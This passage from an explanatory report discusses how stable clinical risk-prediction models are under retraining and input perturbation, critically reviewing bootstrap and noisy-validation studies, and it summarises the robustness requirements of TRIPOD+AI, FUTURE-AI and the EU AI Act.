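| A new sample of 5,000 training patients | 12% | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| Only the random seed, 500 patients | 0% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Only the random seed, 5,000 patients | 0% | 11% | 0% | 2% |

A model trained on 500 patients can therefore pass the 5% limit for perturbations even though a different training sample would have changed more decisions. Changing the seed can also flip decisions in models other than neural networks. Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression with stochastic gradient descent, which processes the training patients in random order. Changing the seed flipped 6% of decisions near the threshold with 500 patients and 13% with 5,000.

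Miller and Blume's heart attack data come from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments that dissolve blood clots. Much of the neural network's variation in these data was too far above the threshold to change decisions, and larger training samples reduced the flips. Miller and Blume show these flip rates only as curves, so they don't provide an exact baseline. They also describe the models as equally good partly because both were 92–93% accurate, but with a death rate of 7%, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 93% accurate.

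Riley and Collins (2023) used data from the same trial in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. They recommend that developers draw at least 200 bootstrap samples of the training data, repeat every step of model building in each one, and apply the resulting models to the original patients. The average absolute difference between these models' predicted risks and the original model's measures how unstable the predictions are.

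| Model | Training patients | Deaths | Average change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.0027 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 21 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression with a LASSO penalty | 752 | 53 | 0.019 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 53 | 0.047 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 53 | 0.019 |

With LASSO, a penalty that can remove features from the model, patients with an original risk of 0.4 typically got risks from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the sample of 752 met Riley and Collins's own minimum size for seven features. With the default random forest, a patient with an original risk of 0.1 could get a risk from 0 to 0.5. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the random forest's average instability by more than half.

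We can roughly convert these changes into flip rates by multiplying them by the density of scores at the threshold. In the hypothetical population used earlier, the density at 0.07 is about 5. An average change of 0.0027 would flip about 1.4% of decisions, and a change of 0.019 would flip almost 10%. Both figures are probably too high, because predictions changed less for low-risk patients than for high-risk ones.

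Developers need to examine such changes near the threshold they use. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* defines high risk as a risk of at least 0.08 and reports that a child with an original risk of 0.20 had bootstrap risks between 0.10 and 0.30. This child would stay in the high-risk group, but we can learn little from this example about a child at 0.09.

A high PFR is still a problem when the retraining rate is also high, because the two have different remedies. If most flips come from retraining, the developer needs more data or a simpler model. Reducing flips from lost codes requires better software.

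### Choosing between equally accurate models

Perturbations can also help a developer choose a model. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, propose a method for small datasets in which many models seem equally good. It works as follows:

1. Train the candidate models and set aside a validation set.
2. Make 100 noisy versions of the validation set, each with seven altered copies of every patient. Numeric features get random noise, and categories sometimes change. The outcomes stay the same.
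3. Score every model on each noisy version.
4. Take the 25th percentile of each model's 100 scores and choose the model with the highest value.

This differs from a flip rate because the scores use the patients' outcomes, so corrective flips raise a model's scores and harmful flips lower them. One of the scores, Intervention Efficiency, compares how many true cases a team reaches by following the model with how many it would reach by picking patients at random. Suppose 15% of all patients return to hospital, but 45% of those the model flags do. A nurse who can call only some of the flagged patients would then reach three times as many true cases as by calling patients at random.

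The simulations used 50 or 100 patients, and the candidate models were ten logistic regressions, each using two of five features. Only one pair of features contained all the real information. When the team could treat 10% or 30% of patients, the method found that pair more often than ordinary validation did in about 90% of the settings. The gain was small with 50 patients and groups that were hard to tell apart, where the method chose the right pair only 42 to 65 more times in 5,000 attempts, or about one percentage point.

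The tests on real data used decision trees trained on subsets of 100 patients, with the remaining patients as an external test set. The table shows how often each method chose the better tree when the team could treat 10% of patients.

| Dataset | Selections | Noisy validation better | Ordinary validation better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 30 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |

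These results are probably too favourable, because Zhang, Tran and Weng report each dataset at the noise level that worked best on the external patients. A hospital would have to choose the level without seeing those results. The best level was 0.01 standard deviations for cervical cancer and 0.3 for breast cancer. On the cervical data, noise of 0.1 or more removed or reversed the advantage when the team could treat at least 30% of patients. Even if the noise level had not been chosen this way, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time, and the selections are not independent because several use the same patients.

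On a different score for cervical cancer, the method did best with noise of a millionth of a standard deviation. Noise that weak barely changes the numeric values, so the benefit probably came from the categorical values, which still changed with a probability of 10%. The breast cancer data contain only numeric measurements, and the weakest noise produced only ties on them.

Zhang, Tran and Weng suggest basing the noise on knowledge of the instruments and measurement procedures. Published data on laboratory variation would be a good starting point, and using them would remove the need to tune the noise on test results.

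### What guidelines and the law require

Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, authors should explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline, has six principles, including robustness, and recommends testing models against the variation found in real use. Neither document sets a maximum flip rate.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and developers must address deliberate manipulation of the inputs where appropriate. The article doesn't prescribe a set of perturbation tests or a maximum flip rate.

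These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and left their obligations unchanged. These systems include those that triage emergency patients. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mainly postponed them.
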